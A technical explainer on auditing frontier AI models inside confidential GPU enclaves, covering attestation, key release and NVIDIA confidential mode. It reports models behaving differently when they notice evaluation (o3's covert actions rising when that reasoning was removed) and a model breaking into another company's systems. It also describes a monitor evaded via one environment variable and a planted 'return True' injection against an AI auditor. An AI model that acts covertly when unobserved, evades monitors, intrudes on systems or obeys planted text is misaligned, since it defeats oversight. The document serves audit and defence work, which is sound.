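# Auditing frontier AI models inside confidential GPUs

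## Why an audit would run inside a sealed machine

A confidential GPU is a data-center processor that can keep the data it works on hidden from whoever runs the machine, and can sign a statement of the hardware and firmware in use. AI companies and outside evaluators have begun to use these processors to audit AI models, with the aim of auditing frontier models, the most capable of their day. The processors appeal to both sides because the company will not hand over its model, and the evaluator would rather not show the company its tests.

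### What each side wants to hide

The developer, the company that owns the model, has the most to lose if someone copies the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and some code to run them has the product. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) write in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer may also want to protect the architecture, the training methods and data, the way the model samples its answers, and even which version is running. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) add in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post for the enclave vendor Tinfoil, that the size of the weights alone can be sensitive.

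The overseer is the outside body that the audit is for, such as an evaluation group, a regulator or possibly, one day, a treaty partner. It needs to keep its test secret because test questions tend to end up in training data, after which a good score means little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong signs of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Leakage can be accidental, but a developer could also game a test deliberately. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected the US emissions test from steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and cut back their emission controls whenever the test was not running. An AI developer would rarely need to detect a test this way, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system being tested. Beers and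 Toner (2025) note in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that a private auditing firm's prompts could also be its intellectual property, which would give it a commercial reason to keep them secret.

Outside evaluators mostly test models through an API, so the developer's servers receive every prompt in plain text. A developer can promise to keep no logs, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify the promise. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld the fully private set. Giving the evaluator a copy of the weights would keep the tests private but expose the developer's model. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

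Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. $P_M$ is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and $R_E$ is what the evaluator needs from the owner. $P_E$ is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and $R_M$ is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both non-empty. The notation helps show which requirements could be relaxed. The owner needs assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds and handles secrets carefully, but doesn't need the test questions themselves. Watching the evaluator work is the obvious way to get that assurance. A machine that could prove to the owner what the evaluator's software is able to do would also provide it, while keeping the questions private.

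But auditors who keep their methods secret from the developer may find less. After reading an audit of one of its models by ARC (the nonprofit evaluator now called METR), Anthropic said it could have helped ARC find more if it had known the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access makes up for much of this, if evaluators accept that they will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew. That seems right for question sets, which lose most of their value once the developer has seen them. It is less convincing for work on a model's internals, where the developer's engineers know things that an outsider would take weeks to work out. An audit of internals might sensibly start with a long briefing from the developer and go private afterwards.

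### How far in the overseer can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. With grey-box access, the evaluator can see the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), see some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for each token), or train it further on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all the activations, change them during computation, obtain gradients (how the output would shift if an internal number changed), and train the model further toward any objective.

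The main argument for giving auditors deeper access is that models have become good at noticing when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) collects the evidence. When Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview, it found awareness of being tested at a rate of 0.8% in what the model wrote and 6.5% in its activations, which Anthropic read partly with probes, small classifiers that detect a concept in the activations. This awareness changes behavior. In a project that Apollo ran with OpenAI, researchers removed the passages in which o3 reasoned about being evaluated, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who has only prompts and answers can't run either experiment. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists other things that black-box tests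 cannot reliably detect, including suppressed capabilities and hazardous knowledge that the developer has not properly removed.

Apollo evaluates models for a living, so it has an interest in better access. The Mythos Preview figures are Anthropic's own, and a probe's reading of an activation is an interpretation that can be wrong. But an outsider with black-box access cannot check the figures or the readings, which supports Apollo's case for better access.

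Auditors' access improved in 2026 but was still not very deep. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). On Charnock and colleagues' scale, raw chains of thought still count as black-box access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance and judge the top two not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. At the highest level, an auditor can rule out material deception by the company.

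An overseer can do white-box work without holding the weights, because a program running next to the model can read its activations and pass on only the results. However, the results also leak information about the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator can work out details of the architecture from token probabilities, and that activations and gradients might reveal parts of the weights.

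### The parties and the machine

Running the audit on confidential hardware adds two more parties. The host operator runs the machine and its data center, so it has administrator rights and physical access. The hardware vendor (Intel or AMD for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPU) builds the chips and vouches for them with signed certificates, so everyone else ends up trusting it. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, Google was both developer and host operator in Trask and colleagues' double-blind test of a Gemini model.

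On an ordinary server, whoever administers the host can read the memory of the programs on it. A trusted execution environment prevents this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) defines it as a processor feature that shields a computation from the rest of the system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the current version, in which the processor encrypts memory with keys that the host's software never holds and the hardware detects tampering. Before sending the machine anything secret, a remote party can check the setup through attestation, a signed report of what the machine started with.

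An enclave for AI work is usually built around a confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual computer with its own operating system. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the design goal is a virtual machine that is hidden from the operator but otherwise works much like any other, so developers don't have to rewrite their programs for it. The virtual machine and the confidential GPUs attached to it form the enclave, which protects weights, prompts and activations in the processor, in GPU memory and on the links between them.

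The enclave holds the target model, meaning the frontier model under audit, and something to question it. A fixed list of prompts is enough for a benchmark, but an investigation needs someone to follow up a strange answer. Trask and colleagues want the enclave's operating system stripped of keyboard, screen and remote login, because an administrator who can log in can also change the software after attestation. A human investigator would therefore have no way to question the model from inside the enclave.

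An auditing agent, an AI system that chooses its own tests and follows up on what it finds, can work inside the sealed machine and send out only its conclusions. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) tries a version of this on code, with an AI auditor, bound to a trusted execution environment, that reads a private codebase and gives yes-or-no answers about it. Such an auditor has to read material from the party it is examining, and that party can plant instructions in it, such as "return True". Part of the paper's defense is a signed transcript that would show the planted text.

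### What the enclave has to guarantee

For both sides to accept the arrangement, they need to know that:

1. the weights stay hidden from the overseer and from the host operator;
2. the overseer's probes stay hidden from the developer;
3. the model inside is the one they agreed on;
4. the software inside is the software they agreed on;
5. only findings of an agreed kind leave.

According to Trask and colleagues, the chip protects a single user from a host in only two ways. The host cannot see the data, and it cannot secretly run a different program and return false results. Memory encryption therefore hides the model's weights from the host operator and, if the developer owns the machine, hides the auditor's probes from the developer's staff.

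The signed report covers much of the fourth guarantee, since it contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software. But the hash is of little use unless the parties can inspect the software or trust someone who has inspected it, because an enclave can correctly attest to a program that copies all its users' data elsewhere.

The rest depends on software, because nothing in the chip prevents the overseer's agent from reading weights in the same protected memory, or the developer's code from recording the probes and sending them to the developer. The third guarantee also needs software. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the parties check the attestation before loading the weights, so a hash of the software does not cover the weights unless that software also hashes them on arrival and reports the result. A match would then show that the weights are the agreed file, but not that customers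 get the same model. Bucknall and colleagues see a motive for developers to swap versions between testing and release.

An egress gate, a checked exit, is meant to let only the findings leave the machine. With an auditing agent, the gate may well be the hardest part to specify, because a long report in free prose can contain much besides findings.

Trask and colleagues use an old puzzle to show how an enclave that protects data from its host can also protect two parties from each other, if they agree on the software it runs. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them launches an enclave with a short open-source program that takes in both balances, outputs the name of the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the hash of the program in the enclave, then send their balances. An audit follows the same pattern, except that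 the two sides may not be able to read the entire program as the millionaires can, because the developer's code for running the model and the overseer's test code may themselves be secret. Whoever launches the enclave can also still switch it off, so this arrangement doesn't guarantee that an unwelcome audit gets finished.

### The alternative: assessors inside the company

The main alternative in 2026 was to place independent evaluators inside the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes evaluators who work much as employees do, usually in the company's offices, with access to its systems, documents and staff. In the first such engagement, in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. One of the flaws they found was that changing a single environment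 variable made the system misclassify agent traffic, which was then much less likely to be reviewed. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, but the investigators could not query the model involved.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October. Сизов (2026) relays the terms from that post in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

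An audit of the target model in an enclave would not have found that environment variable, because the flaw was in the company's systems. When a developer uses its own models internally, much of the risk also lies in those systems: what the agents are allowed to access, who monitors them, and what happens after an alarm is raised. Embedded assessors are plainly better suited to examining these questions.

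However, the evaluators would find it hard to keep a test secret from the developer. To protect intellectual property, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers supply the devices, log what evaluators do, compare it with the agreed scope and screen material before it leaves the building. These precautions are sensible, but they would also let the developer see the probes.

The embedded arrangement requires the developer to trust particular people, bound by nondisclosure agreements and perhaps a waiting period before they may join a competitor. The overseer must trust the company to show its real systems and keep granting access. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks this requires too much trust, since Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has and METR itself acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees. The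 promise not to veto publication, made a month later, addresses part of this concern, but Anthropic can still end the access.

With an enclave, people have to trust the chips and whoever reviewed the code. Trask and colleagues say the protection fails only if the host operator and the hardware manufacturer collude. That slightly overstates the protection, because they also say that a leak of the secrets burned into a chip, or careless handling of the manufacturer's certification keys, would break the root of trust, and either could happen without collusion.

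The two arrangements can be combined, with an embedded team running its secret tests in an enclave on the developer's premises. The choice is narrower when the overseer is a rival government. Charnock and colleagues note that in nuclear safeguards, states must consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. An AI company probably wouldn't issue laptops to a foreign power's officials, but it could run their tests in an enclave without letting the officials in.

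## How a confidential GPU keeps the host out

The administrator of an ordinary server can change its GPU's settings and copy the GPU's memory, including any model weights stored there. NVIDIA's confidential mode prevents both. NVIDIA introduced the mode with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation.

NVIDIA has published only an outline of the design and keeps much of the code secret. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced together a much more detailed account from outside the company. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers (the software that lets an operating system control a device), intercepted the closed-source drivers' calls to other software, and compared their findings with NVIDIA's patents. They studied a single H100 attached to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server, so some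 details may differ on Blackwell.

### What the processor contributes

A confidential GPU only works with a processor that can create confidential virtual machines, using either Intel TDX or AMD SEV. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends the SEV-SNP version of AMD's technology, which also guards against memory tampering.

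When the host starts such a machine, the processor gives it a temporary encryption key that the host never holds. Circuits in the memory controller encrypt the machine's data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back.

Devices such as GPUs, disks and network cards usually read and write a computer's memory directly. The processor blocks them from a confidential virtual machine's private memory because the host might control them. A network card can work without this access because the virtual machine encrypts its data and puts the result in shared memory, and the card sends it on still encrypted. A GPU has to decrypt the data to compute on it, so it needs to share keys with the virtual machine and store the decrypted data where the host can't reach it. In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory is used for this storage, and NVIDIA calls this area the compute protected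 region.

### Starting the GPU

The host operator turns on confidential mode by changing a setting that takes effect at the next reset. Because the operator could leave it off, the other parties rely on attestation to check whether the mode is on. As the GPU boots, it starts several small processors in turn, each of which runs only firmware (a device's built-in software) that NVIDIA has signed.

The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. The driver inside the virtual machine then gives it the location of the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP). That firmware sits in unprotected memory, where the host could alter it, so the FSP copies it and checks NVIDIA's signature before letting it run. This firmware then loads and checks the rest of the GSP's code. From then on, the GSP manages the GPU's resources and communicates only with the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs in the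 kernel, the core of the virtual machine's operating system.

Another processor, SEC2, handles many of the tasks specific to confidential mode. It appears to set up the protected region, switch the GPU into confidential mode and produce the attestation report. It also checks signed commands and wipes memory that programs have finished with. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, and Gu and colleagues could not find out why. The copy engines, which move bulk data between the virtual machine and the GPU, can encrypt and decrypt.

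Some of this account is inferred. Speakers at an NVIDIA conference in 2023 said that the FSP handles attestation and the switch into confidential mode, whereas NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing both. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't matter for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is right for keeping the host out, but an overseer who wanted an expert to review the firmware would need to know which processor does what, and NVIDIA has kept the GPU-side code secret.

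Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs can run on the GPU only after its attestation report passes a check. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) describe a looser rule, in which the driver waits until either the attestation software or the user sets a "GPU-Ready" bit. A user could apparently set the bit without checking anything. That hardly matters to someone protecting only their own data, but in an audit one side may control the virtual machine while the other needs proof. The developer should therefore release the key to its weights only in exchange for a valid report, regardless of whether the bit is set.

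### Agreeing on keys

The virtual machine and the GPU have to agree on keys over a connection that the host can tap. They use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol for authenticating hardware and setting up encrypted sessions with it. The session runs between the kernel part of the driver and the GSP.

The driver and the GPU establish a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In the textbook version, both sides know a public number $g$ and a large prime. The driver picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a$, the GPU picks a secret number $b$ and sends $g^b$, and each side can then compute $g^{ab}$ (all modulo the prime). The host relays the messages but cannot feasibly work out $g^{ab}$ from them. A dishonest host could still try to impersonate each side to the other, so the GPU must also prove its identity with a certificate.

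From this master secret, the driver and the GPU derive 44 session keys on an H100:

- Six protect traffic with the GSP, namely commands and replies, memory transfers and reports of memory faults.
- Six protect commands and data sent to SEC2, including instructions to wipe memory.
- The other 32 belong to the eight logical copy engines. Each engine has separate keys for data going in and data coming out, and for the operating system's kernel and ordinary programs.

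NVIDIA uses an encryption method called AES-GCM, with 256-bit keys. To send a message $P$ under key $K$, the sender computes

$$(C, T) = \mathrm{Enc}_K(IV, P)$$

where $C$ is the encrypted message, $T$ is a tag that reveals tampering, and $IV$ is a 96-bit number that goes up with every message. Because of this number, the same block of data encrypts differently each time. The receiver keeps its own count and ignores any number sent with the message. If the host records a valid message and sends it again later, the counts no longer match and the tag check fails.

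The protection weakens if two messages ever use the same key and the same number, so the software must replace a key before its numbers run out. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this replacement as automatic, but according to NVIDIA's release notes, automatic replacement did not yet work on Blackwell, or on Hopper machines that give all eight GPUs to one virtual machine. On those Hopper machines, users had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys. These restarts would probably be manageable in an audit lasting a few days, provided that someone plans them and repeats the attestation after each one.

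### Closing the GPU to the host

The host normally controls a GPU through windows in the computer's address space. One window, BAR0, gives access to the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status, and others give access to its memory. In confidential mode, a firewall in the GPU blocks the host from the protected region of that memory and hides most of the registers.

Gu and colleagues tested how many registers confidential mode hides. Their program read the entire 16 MB BAR0 window of an H100 four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first with the mode off and then with it on. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error code and 0.02% still returned a non-zero value.

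That 0.02% amounts to 1,042 fields. The host needs some access to manage the GPU, so we should expect a few open registers, but NVIDIA has not published what most of them do. Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain them. Their scan covered only reads, so it doesn't show which registers a host can still write to, and one writable control register might be more useful to an attacker than many readable ones.

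Confidential mode also limits the ways the host could get around the firewall. Many servers have a separate management controller that lets technicians log in remotely, even when the main operating system is down. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in confidential mode this controller can get only basic health information from the GPU. The mode also disables the GPU's hardware debugging port and its performance counters, which record how busy the GPU's parts are and could reveal what a program is doing. A developer mode turns the counters back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

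The GPU also restricts its own programs. Once a compute engine has touched the protected region, any attempt to reach memory outside that region causes a fault. The copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it first. A faulty program on the GPU therefore can't write the weights directly into memory that the host can read. It can still send them to the virtual machine, where other software has to stop them from leaving.

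Commands need protection as well, because a host that could rewrite them could change what the GPU does. Normally the driver writes commands into shared memory and signals the GPU to fetch them. In confidential mode, the part of the driver that manages memory first sends signed commands to SEC2, which uses them to set up 16 launch channels inside the protected region. Each channel then repeatedly decrypts the next batch of commands into protected memory and runs it. These extra steps take time. Gu and colleagues also found that some of the surrounding bookkeeping remains unencrypted.

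### One block of weights, from disk to GPU

A single block of the target model's weights passes through several places before the GPU can use it.

1. **Disk.** The developer encrypts the weights before they reach the machine. The host operator can copy the file but cannot read it.
2. **Private memory of the virtual machine.** Once the attestation evidence has passed its checks, a key-release service sends the decryption key to the virtual machine, as in the process outlined in NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The virtual machine decrypts the block. Any software in it with enough privileges can now read the weights, including the overseer's software if it has those privileges. The host cannot.
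3. **Bounce buffer.** The driver encrypts the block again, with a session key that it shares with a copy engine, and puts the result in shared memory. The host can read this memory, but finds only encrypted data. It can also see how much data passes through and when.
4. **PCIe link.** A copy engine fetches the block over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. Someone who attached a recording device to the link would get the same encrypted data.
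5. **GPU memory.** The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the block and stores it in the protected region. Programs that the virtual machine runs on the GPU can read it, and the virtual machine can copy it back. The firewall keeps the host out.

When the audit ends, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the host can see that memory again.

Outsiders have verified the bounce buffer less than any other step. Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of data path between the virtual machine and the GPU. Model weights use the path for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its GPUs. This was the only path whose security they marked as unknown, because NVIDIA keeps the CUDA software secret. They saw the software fetch the copy engines' keys and call standard encryption functions, and inferred the rest. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the buffer holds only encrypted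 data. This is probably true, but a researcher could easily test it by loading a file with a recognizable pattern onto the GPU and searching the shared memory for that pattern from the host.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes both this route, in which the processor's enclave decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU, and an alternative in which only the GPU can obtain the decryption key. In the alternative, the processor would pass along encrypted weights that it could not read, so the developer would not have to trust the virtual machine's operating system with them. NVIDIA's current design does not work this way.

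### Which attackers the design covers

NVIDIA designed confidential mode to protect against a hostile host operator. In the threat model Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker may control the host's operating system, boot firmware and hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), and may record or alter traffic between the processor and the GPU. The attacker may also install different GPU firmware, move the GPU from one virtual machine to another, or remove it from the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur include basic physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the PCIe link or the memory bus to record the data passing through.

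Confidential GPUs don't protect against denial of service. The host operator can cut the power, disconnect the network or refuse to start the virtual machine. This shouldn't expose the weights, because the temporary keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. But a developer that runs the host could stop an unwelcome audit this way, so the overseer needs a contract or a law that penalizes the developer for doing so.

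The threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections or memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That is reassuring for most cloud customers, but less so for a frontier developer whose weights would sit in a rival government's data center, because the government could afford to ruin GPUs while practicing the attack.

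The GPU's protection also depends on the processor's. The virtual machine fully controls the GPU, so anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can also reach everything on the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite many published attacks on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, which AMD and Intel have had to address with firmware updates.

NVIDIA's documentation describes several arrangements, and not all of them suit an audit. In one, meant for AI labs with dedicated machines, the lab also runs the host, and its administrators remain trusted. This protects the lab from the data center's owner, but if the lab is also the developer under audit, it does not hide the overseer's probes from the lab's administrators. The overseer would need one of the other arrangements, which isolate a virtual machine or a group of containers (packaged programs) from the host's software.

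### Whether Blackwell encrypts its memory

NVIDIA's large data-center GPUs store data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips inside the same package as the GPU. Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts this memory or only blocks access to it.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) says that the Blackwell B100 introduces HBM encryption, although its GPU measurements come from H100s. By contrast, *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise how weights are arranged in GPU memory, says that both Hopper and Blackwell control access to HBM but leave the weights there unencrypted. It explains that the GPU needs to read the weights on every pass through the model, and encrypting them would slow each read too much.

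NVIDIA's documents do not quite settle whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt data in HBM. The August 2025 release notes state that one Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic to and from its memory chips, which sit outside the GPU package. For another, the B200, which uses HBM, the notes mention encryption only for transfers through the bounce buffer. In the white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs as an advance on Hopper but do not mention HBM encryption.

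The B200 probably does not encrypt its HBM. NVIDIA would have had good reason to advertise the feature, as it did for the RTX PRO 6000 on the next page. The difference also fits NVIDIA's threat model. An attacker could try to tap the exposed connections between the RTX PRO 6000 and its memory, but reaching the B200's HBM connections would require opening the package, an attack NVIDIA excludes. Still, NVIDIA has not explicitly said that the B200's HBM is unencrypted, and the RTX PRO 6000 shows that a Blackwell GPU can encrypt memory traffic, at least with slower memory.

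Until NVIDIA says clearly whether the GPU's memory is encrypted, a developer should assume that its model's weights are stored there unencrypted. The host's software can't read them either way. Encryption would matter if someone opened the GPU package and read the memory directly.

### Replacing the bounce buffer

The bounce buffer slows the machine down, because the virtual machine has to encrypt the data in software and copy it through shared memory. It also makes mistakes more likely, because NVIDIA's programmers have to decide which data passing through it needs protection, and can overlook some.

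The planned replacement, known as TEE-I/O or trusted I/O, would let the GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. It combines SPDM with two other standards. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a virtual machine accepts a device into its enclave, and IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware.

The host first assigns the GPU to a virtual machine. A trusted component on the processor's side then contacts its counterpart inside the GPU, checks the GPU's identity and firmware, and passes the evidence to the virtual machine. If the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the processor lets it access private memory. Intel's version uses a marker on each PCIe message to identify trusted traffic, while AMD's keeps a table of each device's security status. The processor, the GPU, and any PCIe switch between them must all support the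 system.

Direct access would require the virtual machine to trust the GPU more. With TDISP, a compromised GPU could reach the virtual machine's private memory, whereas a bounce buffer limits it to what the virtual machine puts into shared memory. In an audit, the GPU already processes the weights and the prompts, so the additional risk would mainly be to other things in the virtual machine, such as the auditing agent's notes or the key to the encrypted weights. That risk seems worth accepting to remove a complicated piece of software from the path.

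TDISP does not appear to have reached a shipping NVIDIA system by mid-2026. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it in one passage as an option for Blackwell with a compatible processor, firmware and driver, but in another as a future feature. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list only configurations with a bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues report that both Hopper and Blackwell still used one with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication only in February 2026, with version 6.19, and more of the necessary code was due in later versions. *The Serialized Bridge*, a June 2026 study of Blackwell's performance in confidential mode, left TDISP to future work.

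## Proving which hardware, software and model are running

A host operator could claim that any server is a sealed enclave, so an attestation report needs a signature that the operator cannot fake. The chip signs the report with a private key that should never leave the chip, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. It is harder to establish whose key it is and what the report covers.

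### From a key in the silicon to a signed GPU report

NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2, one of the GPU's security processors, can use it. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key pair, the attestation key, by combining a secret stored in its fuses with measurements (hashes) of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different attestation key. The GPU signs its attestation reports with the private half of this key pair.

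A verifier, a checking program inside the virtual machine, must first trace the attestation key back to NVIDIA using five certificates, which are signed statements about who owns a public key.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public attestation key; the device identity key signs it |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies the chip as a genuine NVIDIA GPU; NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs it |
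| Provisioner | Driver | Identifies the provisioning authority |
| Model | Driver | Connects the provisioner to the root |
| Root | Driver | Anchors the chain; NVIDIA signs it with its own root key |

The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own, because a tampered driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. It then checks the signatures and queries NVIDIA's online service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. A machine cut off from the internet for an audit would need a way to reach this service, or a recent signed response brought in from outside.

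Next, the verifier requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records. Each holds a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The verifier uses these identifiers to download reference values from NVIDIA, checks their signature and compares them with the records. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

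A match shows that the GPU is running firmware on NVIDIA's list, but not what that firmware does.

### The processor's report

So far, only a program inside the virtual machine has checked the GPU. A remote developer has no reason to trust that program until the processor has measured it.

When an AMD processor starts a confidential virtual machine, it hashes the memory pages that hold the machine's initial software to produce a launch digest. In Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages, the digest covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small starter file system, according to the company's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026). The starter file system contains a hash of the main file system, so a change to either file system changes the launch digest.

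An AMD processor derives its signing key from a secret fused into the chip and the version numbers of its firmware and microcode. AMD certifies that key through an intermediate key and a root key. WhatsApp's app contains the root key and a list of the oldest versions it will accept.

WhatsApp originally read the firmware's version number from the attestation report, where compromised old firmware could have written any number. Meta changed the app to read the number from AMD's certificate, which the firmware cannot forge. Trail of Bits, which audited the system before launch, describes the error in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

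*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel splits attestation between two components. The virtual machine gets a report from Intel's TDX module and passes it to a quoting enclave, a separate protected program on the same host, which signs the report. Another Intel key certifies the quoting enclave's key, and the remote party checks the certificates with Intel.

### Joining the two reports

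A valid processor report and a valid GPU report don't show that the two chips are in the same server. A dishonest host could take the reports from two different machines. To link the reports, designers use a field in the processor's report that the virtual machine can fill with data of its choice. The processor signs this field without interpreting it.

For each connection, Meta's virtual machine generates a new key pair and fills the field with two hashes:

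$$D = H(pk)\,\|\,H(B)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $pk$ is the new public key, $\|$ denotes concatenation, and $B$ is a bundle of evidence. The bundle includes a nonce, a random number that the client has just sent, so an old report would contain the wrong one.

Before Trail of Bits reviewed the system, Meta's reports had no nonce. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and connection keys and reused them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere.

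In Meta's system, the virtual machine checks the GPU at boot against reference values that Meta fetched from NVIDIA beforehand, and shuts down if the check fails. Meta doesn't list the GPU's report among the contents of $B$, and the user's phone never checks the GPU itself. The phone relies on boot software whose hash appears in the processor's report. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for confidential AI services, instead has an outside verifier check both reports and sign a single token that also covers the server's public key. The verifier should be independent of the host operator, so Google, for example, should not verify its own cloud.

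An audit could give the GPU evidence directly to both the developer and the overseer. The virtual machine would send a fresh nonce to the GPU, which would include it in a signed report, and the virtual machine would then add that report to $B$. Each side could check the whole chain with its own software. On a machine with several GPUs, they would have to check each one, and the reports may not cover the software that controls the switches connecting the GPUs.

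### Adding the weights, the agent and its tools

The target model's weights arrive after the processor has computed the launch digest, as would the auditing agent and its tools, so the digest does not cover them. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor's account of its own product, reports that two groups of containers on the same confidential machine have identical launch measurements even if they run entirely different programs.

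One remedy is to put a manifest, a list of expected hashes, in the part of the system that the processor measures. Meta's virtual machine has a package loader that compares each package with such a list before loading it. For an audit, the list might be

$$M = (h_T,\; h_A,\; h_C,\; h_G)$$

with hashes of the target model's weights, the auditing agent's weights, the tool code and the egress gate. The developer would compute $h_T$ and the overseer $h_A$, each without showing the other any weights. If the manifest is part of the measured file system, changing any of the four hashes changes the launch digest. Alternatively, measured software could hash the files as they arrive and put the results in $B$.

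If the overseer put the hash of a short file, such as a single test prompt, in the manifest, the developer could hash likely prompts until one matched. Adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it prevents this.

People can read the code behind $h_C$ and $h_G$ to decide whether it is safe, but they can't do this with the billions of numbers behind $h_A$. The developer can use $h_A$ to confirm that nobody has swapped the auditing agent, but learns almost nothing from it about whether the agent will try to smuggle out secrets. To prevent leaks, the developer has to rely on the code that confines the agent and on the egress gate.

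The manifest should also cover each program's startup settings. Confidential AI's system withholds the key from a program that has the right code but different command-line arguments. This rule makes sense for an audit because a single argument might turn on a debugging log that records every prompt.

### Releasing the keys

Schambach and colleagues describe a system that releases a decryption key only after a series of checks:

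1. The owner of the secret checks a key service, which runs in its own enclave, and gives it a policy listing the acceptable measurements.
2. The virtual machine starts and sends the key service its processor and GPU reports.
3. If both match the policy, the key service gives a measured module in the virtual machine's kernel a signing key.
4. The module hashes the AI application, signs the hash and sends it.
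5. If the hash matches too, the key service sends the decryption key to the application.

Steps 3 to 5 guard against an insider. Many companies manage containers with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine after it has passed attestation. Schambach and colleagues therefore give the key to the application rather than to the whole machine, and disable the kernel features that would let an administrator copy the application's memory. If the developer runs the audit machine, its own staff may have this kind of access, and the overseer's probes would need the same protection.

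An audit has two sets of secrets, so it would need two policies. The developer would release the key to the weights only if the overseer's agreed agent, tools and gate were in place. The overseer would release the key to its probes only if the target model and the developer's code had the agreed hashes. Both encrypted packages should arrive before either side releases a key. Otherwise one side could expose its secrets to the machine even though the other side never sends its package.

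### Why outsiders need to rebuild the software

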